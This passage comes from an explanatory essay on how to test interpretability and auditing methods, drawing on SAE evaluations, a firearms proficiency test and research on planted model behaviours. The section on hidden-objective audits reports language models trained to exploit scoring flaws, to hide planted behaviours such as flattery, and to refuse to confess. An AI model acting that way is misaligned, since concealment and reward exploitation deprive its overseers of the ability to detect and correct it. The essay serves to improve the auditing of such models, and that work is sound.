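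To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues asked them to click on the part of a new photograph where a feature was active, or to describe the feature in words. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about SAE features from six models. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but those features scored lowest on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of them agreed least. Organisers should therefore not use an evaluator's confidence as a measure of accuracy.

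The answer key for the clicking task was itself a heatmap, made with RISE. Colin and colleagues scored the clicks again with a second heatmap method and got broadly the same ranking of models. But both methods could share a fault, so this key is weaker than one based on measured activations.

AI judges make much larger tests possible. For each combination of vision model and photograph collection, Gu and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen features with five pairs of photographs each, or 5,000 pairs. They first excluded features that were active too often or hardly ever, and those without five suitable pairs, so the scores may not apply to an SAE's features as a whole.

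### Audits of models with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic researchers, trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this, then held a blind audit of the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This is good evidence that auditors can find one, but with four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. The only model audited had a hidden objective, so the audit provides no false-alarm rate. The same teams also can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

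Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that AI agents can repeat. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second AI model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, and raised this to 58.0%.

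Tools that examine a model's internal activity did less well. In one type of model, SAEs increased detection of opposition to AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, but they helped little overall. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. A method can therefore produce accurate information without helping the evaluator, and testing the method alone would not reveal this.

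The scoring also rewards correct guesses without penalising wrong ones. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent could make ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could list ten of them and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. The agents evidently did not have this knowledge, but adding models without planted behaviours and penalising wrong guesses would show whether a tool improves detection or just makes agents more suspicious. One tool, meant to make the audited models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they did not have. Agents using it succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

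### Lessons from a firearms test

CTS 23-5262, a 2023 test for firearms examiners, had the opposite gap because it contained no true matches. The company that ran it sent about 280 examiners bullets from a known gun, along with four other bullets, and asked which of the four came from the same gun. Three came from a single different gun, and the fourth came from a gun of another type, which made it easy to exclude. Scurich and Albright calculate that 19.2% of the answers about the three harder bullets were false matches. Nobody can calculate a hit rate or $d'$ from this test, and an examiner who never declares a match would have made no false matches on it.

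According to AFTE's *PTRC Final Report* (2024), from the examiners' professional association, 61 examiners declared at least one match. That is 22% of them. If the errors had been independent, about 47% of examiners would have made at least one:

$$1-(1-0.192)^3\approx 0.47$$

A minority made several errors each, as you would expect, since the three bullets came from the same gun. The 840 answers are therefore much weaker evidence than 840 separate cases would be. The bird test would have the same problem if it used hundreds of heatmaps from each of a few classifiers.

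Some examiners had assumed that the test must include a match. Evaluators of the bird claims could likewise expect half the claims to be true, so the organiser should randomly vary the proportion and tell the evaluators that any number of them could be true.

Nearly half the answers about the three bullets were "inconclusive". One examiner wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed this answer, and guessed. The error rate is 19.2% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 37% (161 of 433) if they are left out. The company scored "inconclusive" as correct partly because it was the most common response, even though the bullets had come from a different gun. If most bird evaluators were misled by the same heatmaps, an answer key based on consensus would mark the few who weren't as wrong.

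Scurich and Albright set out six criteria for a good proficiency test. This checklist is a proposal for applying them to interpretability:

| Criterion | What to check |
|---|---|
| The test separates the best performers from the worst | The planted dependences range from strong to barely measurable |
| Every answer counts towards the score | The organiser fixes the score for "can't tell" beforehand, or asks for confidence ratings instead |
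| The scoring rule is clear and justified | The answer key comes from interventions on the model, not from what most evaluators said |
| Everyone gets comparable material | Evaluators see identical image files, or sets of measured and equal difficulty |
| Irrelevant information stays out | Evaluators do not know who built the models or how many claims are true |
| Nobody verifies an answer after seeing it | Evaluators work alone, and any second evaluator works blind |

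Comparable test material is easier to provide in interpretability than in firearms work, because image files can be copied exactly. One laboratory bought two sets of the CTS firearms test and found marks clear enough for a definite answer in only one, even though the same guns had fired both.

Scurich and Albright recommend confidence ratings as an alternative to "inconclusive". Bird evaluators could rate each claim from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true). The organiser would then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates as if the evaluator had accepted only claims rated 6, then those rated 5 or above, and so on. If $d'$ stays about the same at each cut-off, the assumption of two equally wide bell curves is reasonable. If it changes a lot, the organiser should report the whole set of rates instead of a single $d'$.

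### Whether planted cases are too easy

The main objection to these tests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. For language models, there is good evidence that this happens. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on a single theme. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models made in this way. They ran each model and its original on unrelated text and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first few positions:

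$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activity in a middle layer at position $j$ of text $i$. Translating these differences into words gave terms such as "culinary" for a model with planted facts about baking, although none of the text was about baking. An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without it, the best agent did so for 39%, even after sending each model 50 messages. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

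Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions through a constant slight bias towards cakes. When they removed the difference from the models' activity, the models predicted the training texts less well, and two of the three predicted unrelated text better. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the traces much harder to use. But some models then learned the planted facts less well, so an organiser has to check again that the behaviour is present.

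In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in more realistic ways, either by building the behaviour into the data for one of a model's original training stages or by training a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had it. Both methods often made the behaviour harder to read from the model's internal activity. How easily it could be read still differed greatly between training methods even when the models showed the behaviour about equally often, and no ranking of the standard methods held for every behaviour and interpretability tool.

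Planting can also make a fault unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, looked at 19 of these planted models and found that a tool called the logit lens, which reads internal activity as words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Training can damage a model so much that it no longer resembles anything an auditor would meet. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a planted model's general abilities and how natural its outputs and internal activity are, as well as whether it shows the behaviour. They prefer training on pairs of better and worse answers to training on examples alone, and advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, since this damaged some models. They also suggest blending the planted model's weights with the original's:

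$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

A smaller $q$ keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour.

The bird test avoids one of these problems. The organiser trains both sets of classifiers from scratch on the same pictures, so there is no recently fine-tuned theme to detect. The test could still be too easy if every planted classifier relies entirely on the background, while the team's classifier relies on it a little. The organiser could make harder cases by training some classifiers on collections in which the background matches the bird 60%, 75% or 95% of the time, then using the background swap to measure how much each one relies on the background.

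The results should then report $d'$ separately for each level of dependence. Suppose the careful auditor scores 1.4 when swapping the background changes 80% of a classifier's labels, but only 0.2 when it changes 10%. The agency's limit in the registered test was 5 points, so the agency would learn almost nothing from this auditor's reading of the team's heatmaps about whether the classifier is good enough.
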